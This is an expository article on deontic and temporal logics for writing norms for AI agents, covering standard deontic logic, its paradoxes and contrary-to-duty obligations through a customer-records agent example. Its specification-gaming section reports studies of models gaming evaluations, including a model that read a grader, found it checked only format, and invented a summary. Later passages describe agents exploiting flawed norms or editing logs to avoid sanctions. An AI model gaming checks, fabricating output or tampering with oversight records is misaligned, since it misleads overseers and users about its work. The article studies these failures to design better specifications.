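# Deontic and Temporal Logics for Specifying Norms for AI Agents

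## Norms, formal specifications and specification gaming

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Philosophers developed it to study moral and legal reasoning. Temporal logic describes how events may unfold over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and computer scientists adopted it to check that programs behave correctly. Researchers now use both to write rules for AI agents (programs that choose their own actions to complete a task) in a form that a machine can check, train on or enforce.

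Modern deontic logic dates from 1951, when the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright modeled a symbolic logic of obligation on the logic of necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the analogy between duty and necessity back to tenth-century Islamic thought. Both logics use modal operators, expressions such as "it is necessary that" and "it is obligatory that" which turn one sentence into another. The truth of a sentence with a modal operator depends on what holds at other possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, at which each sentence is either true or false. The analogy fails in a way that matters for machines, because whatever is necessary is true, but what is obligatory may never happen, since agents break rules.

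### Norms and hard constraints

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, may do or must not do. Traffic laws, the custom of queuing and a company's policy on customer data are all norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can depart from a norm's wording. The agent violates the norm when the norm applies, no exception holds and the agent does otherwise. If an exception holds, it defeats the norm, and the same act is not a violation. For example, a self-driving car should keep off the pavement, but it may need to mount the pavement to let a fire engine past.

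A hard constraint makes unwanted behaviour impossible, while a norm can be violated. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions for software agents, illustrates the difference with train tickets. A rule that passengers must hold a ticket is a norm, and a barrier that keeps anyone without one off the platform is a constraint. Specialists call the barrier approach regimentation, and they call it enforcement when the agent keeps the choice and someone detects and punishes violations. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes regimentation for the agents that will run heating and other equipment in buildings. A program would check each agent's commands and block forbidden ones before they reach the machinery. Ghoroghi concedes that this check is only as reliable as its model of the building, which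 may be wrong because sensors drift and models contain mistakes.

According to *Governing Governance*, regimentation has two drawbacks: the barrier is often impossible to build, and it leaves no room for exceptional cases in which an agent should break the rule, such as speeding in an emergency. A designer could build exceptions into the barrier, but would have to foresee them all. With a norm, someone can review a breach afterwards and excuse it.

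Norms also cover more than safety. *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (Emery Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni, AIhub, 2025) describes a car that satisfies every safety constraint but drives so oddly or rudely that the human drivers around it react dangerously.

### The agent and its reward

A norm also differs from a reward. Explaining the difference requires a model of the agent, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, an agent finds, through trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

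*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The city is a grid and each cell is a state. The drone has four actions (up, down, left, right), each of which succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise sends the drone in one of the other directions. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point in every other cell. The best policy under this reward is to take the shortest route. But the designers also want the drone to stay away from a children's playground, where an accidental leak would be especially bad.

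Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A run that yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In a simplified version of the drone's task, moves never fail, the run ends at the hospital and γ is 0.9. A direct route of four moves, the second of which enters the playground, is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. A detour of six moves is worth about 1.81, so the drone crosses the playground.

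The designers could add an extra penalty for entering the playground. The detour becomes the better route once this penalty exceeds about 3.1, so suppose they set it at 4. If someone later doubles the hospital's reward to 20 because patients' needs have become more urgent, the penalty needed rises to about 4.6. The drone then goes back to crossing the playground, although nobody meant to change the rule about playgrounds.

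An agent can trade off a reward because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. Read as a norm, "Keep out of the playground" does not allow such a trade. Alcaraz raises this objection to AJAR, an earlier framework that turned moral judgements into numbers and combined them with the reward for the task. Alcaraz, who helped design AJAR, accepts its approach where the designer wants a compromise between values, but rejects it where compliance is an obligation.

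Approaches differ in whether they separate norms from reward. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), an agent compares plans by their overall utility, which counts both the goals a plan reaches and the norms it follows or breaks. A norm therefore behaves much like another reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the two separate. Their home-care robot reminds a person to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast, and it earns reward for finishing these tasks quickly. The norms limit how it may do so: breakfast follows the shower on most days, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over her coffee. The mathematical problem is then to find the highest-reward policy among those that satisfy the norms.

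Formal specifications can still require someone to choose a number, though. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas make the drone's obligation probabilistic because the drone sometimes slips sideways, so it cannot be guaranteed to avoid the playground. One of their formulas requires it to stay out in at least 75% of possible runs, and somebody has to choose that threshold. Makarova and Abbas reply to this kind of worry that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of a system's components. That seems fair for a drone in the wind, but it is less obvious where a threshold for respecting somebody's privacy would come from.

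Norms, constraints and rewards differ as kinds of rule, whatever method an engineer uses to get an agent to follow them. To get an agent to follow a norm, for example, an engineer may train it with penalties or block some of its actions.

### Traces and labels

To check whether the drone followed its norm, a machine needs a description of what the drone did that includes more than coordinates. A formula about playgrounds applies to a cell only if someone has recorded that the cell contains a playground. The labelling function records this information by mapping each state (in some versions, each action) to the set of basic propositions that are true of it.

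A trace is the sequence of states and actions that one run of an agent produces, described by which basic propositions hold at each step. For the drone's direct route, with ∅ for a cell that has no label, the trace is:

∅, ∅, {playground}, ∅, {hospital}

The detour produces six empty sets followed by {hospital}. A program that checks the norm uses only these sequences. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) makes the general point that a formula can refer to what happens inside the MDP only through labels. If two runs have the same labels in the same order, no formula can distinguish them.

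Someone must also set the rules for which label applies to which facts. Deontic logicians call these rules constitutive norms and write them in the form "X counts as Y". In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it, provided that the person is not the shop's manager. A camera does not record that an item is stolen, so a system needs this constitutive norm before it can check a norm against theft.

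### Specification gaming

A specification is a statement of a task, used to train or evaluate an agent. It may be a reward, a set of tests or a logical formula. Specification gaming means satisfying the specification without achieving what its designer intended. When the specification is a reward, many researchers call this reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its standard definition and collected about 60 cases. In one case, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

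A checker can flag a rule violation in an agent's trace, provided that the labels are right. Specification gaming is a different failure because the checker classifies the trace as compliant.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation but developers or users did not intend it. One of their eight test settings is a data-entry job. The model has a command line and a folder of tasks, each described in its own text file, and must save all its answers to a single file. One of the text files, which should have contained an article to summarise, is empty. According to the prompt, a loose check will look for an answer to every task in the correct basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the scoring program, found that it tested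 only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

The experimenters more or less pointed the model to the loophole, so the case is evidence that it will use a gap but not good evidence of its skill at finding one. Every frontier model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in a majority of the settings, several of which involve no programming. In one of these, a customer-service agent is told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the test is whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. The experimenters also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Newer models also game their specifications. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluator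 METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding benchmark.

Specification gaming may arise from a flawed measure of success or from a mistake about the agent's environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) sorts its firsthand accounts partly along this line. Some systems exploited a flawed training signal, as the Lego arm did, which a better-written reward might have prevented. Others did things that the developers thought the environment made impossible.

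### A records agent and two rival theses

Consider an agent that maintains a company's customer database under three norms:

- **N1.** The agent must not delete a customer record without approval.
- **N2.** If it does delete a record without approval, it must restore the record by the end of the day.
- **N3.** The agent may delete a record without approval when the record is a duplicate.

Suppose the company's purpose is that no customer's information should disappear unless a person decides that it should. N1 is a plain prohibition. N2 applies when the agent has already violated N1. N3 is an exception that defeats N1 for duplicates. Deleting a duplicate therefore violates no norm, so the agent does not have to restore it.

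The company could instead have imposed a hard constraint by making the database refuse every deletion that lacks an approval code. N2 would then be unnecessary, but duplicates would accumulate until someone added N3 to the database's check. Or the company could have given the agent one point for each request it closes and subtracted five for each unapproved deletion. The agent would then gain a net point from an unapproved deletion that closes six requests.

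The company could instead keep the three norms but write them in a formal language, precisely enough for a program to decide from any trace whether the agent complied. Would this stop the agent from following the letter of the norms while defeating their purpose?

One view, which we can call the removal thesis, is that exact norms would eliminate specification gaming, because gaming exploits vague instructions and rewards that only approximate what the designer wants. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas make a related but more modest argument that an explicit, legible obligation avoids the pitfalls of adjusting rewards, which becomes more arbitrary as moral conflicts multiply. Their argument concerns the designer's difficulty in balancing rewards, while the removal thesis also makes a claim about how far the agent can still exploit its specification.

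The relocation thesis holds that making a norm exact only moves the gaming into whatever the formalism leaves unstated. For the records agent, that might be a label (whether blanking every field of a record counts as deleting it), a condition (when the day ends for a company with offices on three continents), an exception (who decides that a record is a duplicate) or an assumption about the environment (that every deletion appears in the log). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a compact version of the thesis. Its model earned reward for programs that a verifier had checked against a formal contract, and some of these programs met the contract without solving the task. The paper concludes that the verifier reward had "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given".

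A defender of the removal thesis will answer that those contracts were too weak and should be strengthened. The dispute is over whether the process of strengthening them would ever end.

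## Standard deontic logic and its paradoxes

To write N1 in a formal language, a designer needs symbols for "must", "may" and "must not", and rules for what follows from them. Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the best-known system that supplies both, but its failures are also well known. The survey chapter *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) calls the name a misnomer because specialists no longer treat the system as a standard. SDL is still the place to start because most later logics began as repairs to it.

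### From von Wright to SDL

Von Wright's 1951 paper takes permission as basic. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if leaving it undone is forbidden. With P for "permitted", F for "forbidden", O for "obligatory" and ¬ for "not":

- Fp = ¬Pp
- Op = ¬P¬p

Most later logicians start from O instead and define Pp as ¬O¬p and Fp as O¬p. The three notions are related in the same way under either approach.

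Von Wright added two principles. The first is that a choice between two acts is permitted exactly when at least one of the acts is permitted. The second is that, for any act, at least one of doing it and not doing it is permitted. He could then test a formula with a table. Two acts A and B can combine in four ways (both, only A, only B, neither), and each combination is either permitted or not, which gives 16 cases. The second principle rules out the case in which all four combinations are forbidden. A formula about A and B is a law of the logic if it is true in all 15 remaining cases.

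The letters in this system stood for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, not sentences. Von Wright therefore had no formula for "this is obligatory and the agent did not do it", as McNamara points out in the handbook version of his Stanford entry. This is the most basic statement a compliance checker needs. In the mid-1950s, Arthur Prior, Alan Anderson, Stig Kanger and Jaakko Hintikka let the letters stand for sentences, and von Wright soon did the same.

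SDL consists of ordinary propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if") plus two axioms and a rule:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "p only if q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- **Necessitation:** if logic alone proves p, then Op is a theorem as well.

Necessitation has the odd result that it is obligatory for it to rain or not rain. Von Wright rejected the rule in 1951 because he could find no logical argument for making tautologies obligatory. Later logicians mostly accepted it as a convenience, since it places SDL in a well-studied family of modal logics.

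K and necessitation together imply the rule RM: if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. Most of the problems described below come from RM.

### Ideal worlds

The semantics of SDL assigns to each possible world a set of ideal worlds, in which everything that ought to happen does happen. Op is true at a world if p is true in all of its ideal worlds, and Pp is true if p is true in at least one. Axiom D holds because every world must have at least one ideal world.

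In a small model for N1, let d be "the agent deletes a customer record without approval" and a be "the agent obtains approval".

| World | What happens | d | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ (actual) | The agent deletes a record without approval | true | false |
| w₂ (ideal) | The agent obtains approval and deletes the record | false | true |
| w₃ (ideal) | The agent leaves the record alone | false | false |

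N1, the formula O¬d, is true at w₁ because d is false in both ideal worlds. But d is true at w₁, so the agent has violated N1. Pa and P¬a are both true at w₁, because a is true in one ideal world and false in the other. The agent may therefore seek approval but need not.

The model classes each world as either ideal or non-ideal. If the agent wiped the entire database, the resulting world would be non-ideal, but the semantics would not rank it as worse than w₁. N2, the duty to restore a wrongly deleted record, concerns what to do in a non-ideal world, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that SDL cannot represent such duties faithfully.

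### Ross's paradox

Suppose an agent has to mail a letter. Let m be "the agent mails the letter" and b be "the agent burns the letter".

1. Om (the instruction)
2. m → (m ∨ b) (a tautology, where ∨ means "or")
3. Om → O(m ∨ b) (from 2, by RM)
4. O(m ∨ b) (from 1 and 3)

In standard deontic logic, an agent that ought to mail a letter also ought to mail it or burn it. The Danish jurist Alf Ross published this example in 1941 as an objection to any logic of commands.

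The usual reply accepts step 4 but holds that it is harmless. Burning the letter satisfies O(m ∨ b) but not Om, and no step of the proof makes burning permissible. Von Wright (1967), in *Deontic Logics*, reports that he tried to be satisfied with this reply and never quite succeeded. According to the logician Jörg Hansen, the inference remains strange because anyone who accepts it must also accept that burning the letter satisfies an imperative, namely the derived one.

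*New Foundations for Imperative Logic II* (Vranas 2011) distinguishes two properties that an inference from one command to another may preserve. It may preserve obedience, so that anyone who obeys the premise also obeys the conclusion, or bindingness, so that the conclusion binds you whenever the premise does. Ross's inference from "mail the letter" to "mail it or burn it" preserves obedience, because anyone who mails the letter has mailed it or burned it. But an agent that has obeyed "mail it or burn it" has not necessarily obeyed "mail the letter".

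The reply therefore works only if whoever judges the agent still has the original obligation and checks whether the agent met it. A system can easily fail this condition. Suppose a planning program derives O(m ∨ b) and gives it to a second agent as its whole task. The second agent never received Om, so it can complete its task by burning the letter. Or suppose an agent's score is the percentage of its obligations, including derived ones, that it meets. RM generates endless obligations of the form "mail the letter, or burn it, or do something else", and burning the letter satisfies all of them. If the agent can choose which of these to list, it might burn the letter and score close to 100%.

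Adding a fallback rule would make the problem worse. Persson's *Alf Ross' paradox* discusses two principles from which the philosopher Sven Danielsson starts. One is essentially RM. The other is that if you ought to do one thing or another, and you do not do the first, then you ought to do the second. Together they imply that an agent who ought to mail a letter and does not mail it ought to burn it. SDL does not contain the second principle. If the agent mails the letter in every ideal world and burns it in none, O(m ∨ b) is true and Ob is false, whatever the agent actually does. However, a planner that tries the next option on its list whenever one fails follows that principle, even if its designer never wrote it down.

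The safest design keeps a list of the norms that somebody issued and treats every other O-formula as a statement about what the list requires. Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* gives this design some philosophical support, arguing that there is no logic of imperatives as such, but that people can still reason about what they ought to do according to given imperatives. If the list contains an order to mail the letter, "The agent ought to mail the letter or burn it" is true, but nobody gave that order, so the agent gets no credit for satisfying it.

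Another option is to give up RM, but this means giving up another plausible rule as well. Danielsson (2008), in *Alf Ross igen*, remarks that not much of von Wright's 1951 logic would survive without RM. Most people would want to keep the rule that if an agent ought to encrypt a record and log the change, then it ought to encrypt the record; in symbols, O(p ∧ q) → Op, where ∧ means "and". Now suppose q follows logically from p. Then p is equivalent to p ∧ q. If a logic lets equivalent sentences replace each other after O, Op gives O(p ∧ q), and this splits to give Oq, which is the inference RM allows. A designer who drops RM must therefore also stop splitting conjunctions or stop treating equivalent sentences alike, and the latter would make an agent's duties depend on how somebody phrased them.

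### The Good Samaritan

Prior published another consequence of RM in 1958. Suppose someone has robbed Smith, and Jones ought to help him. Let h be "Jones helps Smith" and r be "someone has robbed Smith".

1. O(h ∧ r) (the duty to help a robbed man)
2. (h ∧ r) → r (a tautology)
3. O(h ∧ r) → Or (from 2, by RM)
4. Or (from 1 and 3)

Someone, it follows, ought to have robbed Smith.

The records agent could meet the same problem. Its company might add a rule that the agent ought to notify any customer whose record it has deleted without approval. If n is "the agent notifies the customer", a careless engineer would write O(n ∧ d), and Od follows. This is worse than Ross's derived obligation, which only adds another way to satisfy a formula, because Od requires what N1 forbids. An agent acting on Od would delete a record without approval. A consistency check will find the error only if N1 is in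 the same rulebook, where D makes the two obligations inconsistent.

Several philosophers, including Héctor-Neri Castañeda, think that the translation into logic is wrong. The robbery is the circumstance that creates the duty, so it belongs outside the O, as in r → Oh. From this and r we can infer Oh but not Or. An engineer could adopt the convention of putting inside O only what the agent is supposed to bring about.

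A variant by the logician Lennart Åqvist, in which a bank guard ought to know that a robbery is under way, shows where that convention fails. The example can be adapted to a program that monitors the records agent. Let Kd be "the monitor knows that d". The engineer follows the convention and writes d → OKd, meaning that if the agent deletes a record without approval, the monitor ought to know. Now suppose the agent does so.

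1. d (the agent has deleted a record without approval)
2. OKd (from 1 and the monitoring rule)
3. Kd → d (nobody can know something false)
4. Od (from 2 and 3, by RM)

The engineer took d out of the scope of O, but knowing d entails d, so SDL still derives that d ought to be the case. Duties to detect a breach or to report it truthfully have the same structure, so once the first breach occurs, a sensible oversight rule implies in SDL that the breach ought to happen. An agent that plans by deriving its own duties might draw this conclusion, although a checker that compares traces only with the norms on its list would not.

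### Permission to choose

A manager tells the records agent, "You may archive this duplicate or delete it." English speakers understand that the agent may do either. Let p be "the agent archives the duplicate" and q be "the agent deletes it". In SDL, P(p ∨ q) does not entail Pp ∧ Pq, because P(p ∨ q) is true if the agent archives the duplicate in some ideal world, even if deletion is forbidden. Von Wright used this weaker reading in 1951, when he wrote that speaking loudly or smoking is permitted in a reading room if and only if at least one of them is permitted. He conceded in a note that people sometimes mean more than this by "or".

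The obvious repair is to add the missing inference as an axiom, but the result is a disaster:

1. P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq) (the new axiom)
2. Pp → P(p ∨ q) (from RM and the definition of P)
3. Pp → Pq (from 1 and 2)

Since q can be any sentence, permission to do one thing implies permission to do anything. Nothing can be obligatory either. If p were obligatory, D would imply that p is permitted, and step 3 would then imply that ¬p is permitted, so p would not be obligatory. An agent that reasoned with this axiom could derive permission to empty the database from permission to archive a single file.

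Without the axiom, the danger is that the formula and the English sentence differ in meaning. An engineer might transcribe the manager's sentence as P(p ∨ q), and a language model that later reads the formula might interpret it as an English speaker would interpret the sentence. The agent could then delete a duplicate that the formula did not permit it to delete. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen suggested in 1971 that the puzzle is not a real one, because anyone who means to permit each act can write Pp ∧ Pq. That solves the problem for an author who notices it.

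Von Wright wanted a deeper solution, and in 1967 he considered a stricter kind of permission, under which (roughly) p is permitted only if every world where p is true is permitted. Permission to choose then works as English speakers expect, without the collapse, and the matching concept of obligation avoids Ross's paradox. But this strict permission creates a new paradox, because Pp entails P(p ∧ q). In von Wright's example, permission to enjoy life entails permission to enjoy life and commit murder. Similarly, permission to delete a duplicate would cover deleting the duplicate and sending the customer's details to a stranger. Von Wright concluded that there are several concepts of permission and obligation, and that no single logic captures all our intuitions about them. *A Lewisian taxonomy for deontic logic* likewise argues that Ross's paradox has no one correct solution.

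### Conflicting obligations

Company policies often clash. Suppose one policy requires the records agent to keep every invoice for seven years, and another requires it to erase a customer's data on request. A customer with a recent invoice asks the agent to erase their data. Let k be "the agent keeps the invoice".

1. Ok (retention policy)
2. O¬k (privacy policy)
3. k → (¬k → (k ∧ ¬k)) (a tautology)
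4. O(k ∧ ¬k) (necessitation applied to 3, then K twice, with 1 and 2)
5. O¬(k ∧ ¬k) (necessitation, since no contradiction is true)
6. ¬O(k ∧ ¬k) (from 5, by D)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Axiom D would have produced a contradiction directly from lines 1 and 2, but the longer derivation also shows that SDL does not distinguish between two conflicting obligations and a single obligation to do the logically impossible. McNamara objects that these seem to be different predicaments. The example above supports his objection, since the agent has two reasonable instructions and neither requires it to both keep and erase the invoice.

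An agent could exploit this paradox without any mistranslation or odd scoring rule. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that searches for a proof that it may delete the whole database will find one. The agent might also be able to create the contradiction itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who promises one friend that they will attend a meeting and another that they will stay away, and a customer-service agent that can make commitments could do the same. By one of von Wright's 1951 laws, an act that commits us to a choice between forbidden alternatives is itself forbidden, so the agent should not have made the second promise. But if both promises now bind it, SDL cannot describe its situation consistently.

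Deleting D does not help much. It removes the contradiction but leaves O(k ∧ ¬k), and since every sentence follows from k ∧ ¬k, RM then makes every sentence obligatory. Around 1980, Brian Chellas and, separately, Peter Schotch and Raymond Jennings built weaker logics that block the step from two conflicting obligations to an obligation to do the impossible. Other logicians rank the norms, so that helping a choking child overrides a lunch appointment. A ranking could also put privacy above retention. Someone has to supply the ranking, and an agent that finds a mistake in it can still exploit it, though the agent can no longer derive arbitrary conclusions.

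Another approach is to describe the policies rather than treat them as truths to reason from. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, report an argument by the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón that a logic of statements about norms should tolerate conflicts, since a person can describe an inconsistent rulebook consistently. "The retention policy requires k" and "the privacy policy requires ¬k" are both true. A program that stores norms in this form can report the clash to a manager. Von Wright's last works take a related view. According to Žarnić's *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities*, they treat deontic logic as a study of the conditions that rational norm-giving must satisfy. On that view, D is a standard for the company's policy writers, who should check the rulebook before an agent receives it.

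### Anderson's reduction

Anderson proposed to define obligation in terms of necessity. Let s mean that a sanction is due, and let □ mean "necessarily". Then:

Op = □(¬p → s)

Anderson defined "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, failure to do p brings the sanction", so N1 becomes □(d → s). He needed only one special axiom, ¬□s, meaning that the sanction is not inevitable. Kanger independently developed an equivalent version, in which p is obligatory if it necessarily holds whenever all normative demands are met.

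Axiom D is now easy to prove. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, the sanction would follow whether or not p was done, so it would be inevitable, which the special axiom rules out. The other principles of SDL are also provable, so the paradoxes remain. For example, if not mailing the letter brings the sanction, then so does neither mailing nor burning it, which makes it obligatory to mail or burn the letter, as in Ross's paradox.

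A lot depends on what s means. If it means that somebody actually punishes the agent, N1 lapses as soon as the agent could delete a record without being caught, because □(d → s) is then false. Anderson spoke of liability to a sanction, which an undetected offender still has. One can also read s as "someone has violated a norm", but the definition of obligation then looks circular. This need not bother an engineer, for whom s is a variable that some program sets. The engineer's concern is who controls the variable. If s is a flag computed from a log that the agent can edit, the agent can break N1 and leave the flag unset. (The numerical penalties of reinforcement learning, which come later, raise this problem again.)

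Unlike SDL, the reduction also implies that whatever is obligatory is possible. If an obligatory p were impossible, ¬p would be necessary, and the sanction would be inevitable. This principle, known as Kant's law, gives the wrong result when the agent is responsible for the impossibility. McNamara's example is a man who owes $10 and has just gambled away his last dime. Similarly, if the records agent destroys the backup from which it was supposed to restore a record, restoration becomes impossible, so by Kant's law the agent has no duty to restore the record. Richmond Thomason suggested in 1981 that we should sometimes judge the present against the best options that used to be open. To do this, the checker has to store what the agent could have done before it destroyed the backup, but SDL cannot refer to earlier times.

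### Weak and strong permission

In SDL, Pp means only that ¬p is not obligatory. Von Wright later called this weak permission, which means that no norm forbids the act. An act is strongly permitted if an authority has considered it and decided to allow it. N3 is a strong permission because somebody at the company considered duplicates and made an exception for them.

SDL cannot hold N3 and N1 together. Let u be "the record is a duplicate", so that N3 is P(d ∧ u).

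1. O¬d (N1)
2. ¬d → ¬(d ∧ u) (a tautology)
3. O¬(d ∧ u) (from 1 and 2, by RM)
4. ¬P(d ∧ u) (from 3, by the definition of P)

Line 4 is the negation of N3. Writing N3 as u → Pd does not help, because when a record is a duplicate, Pd follows and contradicts N1. The company would have to rewrite N1 as O¬(d ∧ ¬u), which forbids unapproved deletion only of records that are not duplicates, and then rewrite it again for every further exception. Broersen and colleagues note that later systems have a separate notion of permission for exceptions to existing obligations.

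After the rewriting, deletion of duplicates is only weakly permitted. If the company later forbids all deletions during an audit, that permission disappears without causing a conflict that would alert anyone. An explicit N3 would conflict with the new rule, and somebody would have to decide which one prevails.

The distinction matters most for acts that nobody considered. Suppose the agent blanks every field of a customer's record, and this does not count as deletion. N1, N2 and N3 neither forbid it nor allow it. SDL has a theorem that every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional, but the company's norms do not settle which this act is, so the program that checks the agent needs a default. If the program treats an act as permitted whenever it cannot prove the act forbidden, the agent may blank the record. Lawyers defend a similar default for citizens under the maxim that there is no crime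 without a law. Von Wright doubted in 1967 that logic alone makes it true that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. In *Directives and Norms* (1968), Alf Ross contests von Wright's closely related claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of obligation.

The opposite default forbids everything that the norms do not expressly permit. Applied without limits, it is inconsistent. If no norm permits opening a file and no norm permits leaving it closed, both are forbidden, which violates D. A workable version applies only to the agent's actions and always lets it refrain unless a norm requires it to act. The agent then may not blank the record until someone allows it to, but the company has to write a long list of permissions before the agent can do much work.

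## Obligations that arise when another is broken

N2 requires the records agent to restore any record that it has deleted without approval. It is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that comes into force when the agent has violated another obligation, here N1. Agents need such obligations because they misread instructions and act on stale data. McNamara and Prakken report that designers of fault-tolerant systems have used deontic logic to specify how a system must correct itself after it misbehaves. Broersen and colleagues consider contrary-to-duty obligations especially important for autonomous agents, which may decide to break a rule.

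Chisholm's example shows what happens when someone tries to write such a norm in SDL.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm (1963) described a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Nothing here seems contradictory. Jones has let his neighbours down, and he should at least not raise their hopes. Let h be "Jones goes to help" and t be "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation into SDL is:

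1. Oh
2. O(h → t)
3. ¬h → O¬t
4. ¬h
5. Ot (from 1 and 2, by K)
6. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
7. ¬O¬t (from 5, by D)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, and dropping D would again leave every sentence obligatory.

The translation puts O in front of the whole conditional in line 2 but only in front of the second half in line 3. Changing either line to match the other makes one of the sentences redundant. If line 2 becomes h → Ot, it follows from ¬h, because a conditional with a false first half is true in propositional logic, so sentence 2 adds nothing to sentence 4. If line 3 becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from Oh by RM, because h → (¬h → ¬t) is a tautology, so sentence 3 adds nothing to sentence 1. Making both changes produces both redundancies. *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won, 2021) tabulates all four combinations.

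Redundancy would make N2 useless. Let d be "the agent deletes a customer record without approval", as before, and let r be "the agent restores the record from a backup". If the company writes N2 as O(d → r), the formula follows from N1 alone. But so does O(d → x) for any x, including ¬r and "the agent destroys the backup". The formula therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer restoring the record to destroying the backup.

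The company's norms could also produce Chisholm's contradiction. Restoring a record overwrites the customer's latest details with an old copy, so the company would be sensible to add a fourth norm, N4, which forbids the agent from restoring a record it has not deleted. If N1 is formalized as O¬d, N2 as d → Or and N4 as O(¬d → ¬r), the first unapproved deletion makes the rulebook inconsistent.

### Gentle murder and the holiday cottage

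In N2, the agent deletes the record first and restores it later, and this order suggests a way to avoid the conflict. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer, 1983) retells Chisholm's story with a woman called Arabella, who at first ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and call to announce the visit. Once it is settled that she is not going, she ought not to call. The two obligations about calling hold at different times, so they do not conflict.

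This reply does not work for James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murder (1984). Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Let k be "Smith murders Jones" and g be "Smith murders Jones gently".

1. O¬k
2. k → Og
3. k
4. Og (from 2 and 3)
5. g → k (a gentle murder is a murder)
6. Ok (from 4 and 5, by RM)

By D, line 6 contradicts line 1. The murder and its gentleness happen at the same time, so attaching times to obligations cannot separate them. Claßen and Delgrande's *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* gives a less violent example, in which a household robot should leave an antique vase alone but must be gentle with it whenever moving it is unavoidable.

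Rejecting RM would block line 6. Prakken and Sergot reply in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* that someone told not to kill must surely be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling, an inference that requires RM, or at least a restricted form of it.

They also devised examples that involve no actions at all, taken from imaginary regulations for a holiday cottage:

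1. No dogs are allowed.
2. A cottage without a dog must not have a warning sign.
3. A cottage with a dog must have one.

The dog and the sign are present at the same time, and the rule against dogs still applies, since the owner can be fined for having one. Adding time does not fully solve Chisholm's original example either. As McNamara and Prakken point out, Jones may decide not to go while he can still change his mind, so his decision does not yet settle that he will stay at home.

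### Ranking worlds

The best-known repair replaces SDL's two classes of world with a ranking. Bengt Hansson proposed it in 1969 and David Lewis developed it in the 1970s. The formula O(q|p), a dyadic obligation, means that q is obligatory given p. It is true if q is true in all the best of the worlds where p is true (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023, *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*). Plain Oq means that q is true in all the best worlds overall.

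For the records agent, we can rank four worlds by how many of N1, N2 and N4 they violate.

| Rank | What happens | d | r | Norms violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No unapproved deletion, no restoration | false | false | none |
| 2 | Unapproved deletion, then restoration | true | true | N1 |
| 2 | No unapproved deletion, needless restoration | false | true | N4 |
| 3 | Unapproved deletion, no restoration | true | false | N1, N2 |

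The verdicts are as follows:

- O¬d is true, because d is false in the best world. This is N1.
- O(r|d) is true, because the better of the two worlds with a deletion is the one where the agent restores the record. This is N2.
- O(¬r|¬d) is true, because the better of the two worlds without a deletion is the one without a restoration. This is N4.

All three hold at once even if the agent has deleted a record and left it deleted. N2 is also now independent of N1, because if the two worlds with a deletion swapped places, N1 would still be true but N2 would be false. The gentle murder case works the same way. Smith does not murder anyone in the best worlds, and he murders gently in the best of the worlds where he murders, so O¬k and O(g|k) are both true.

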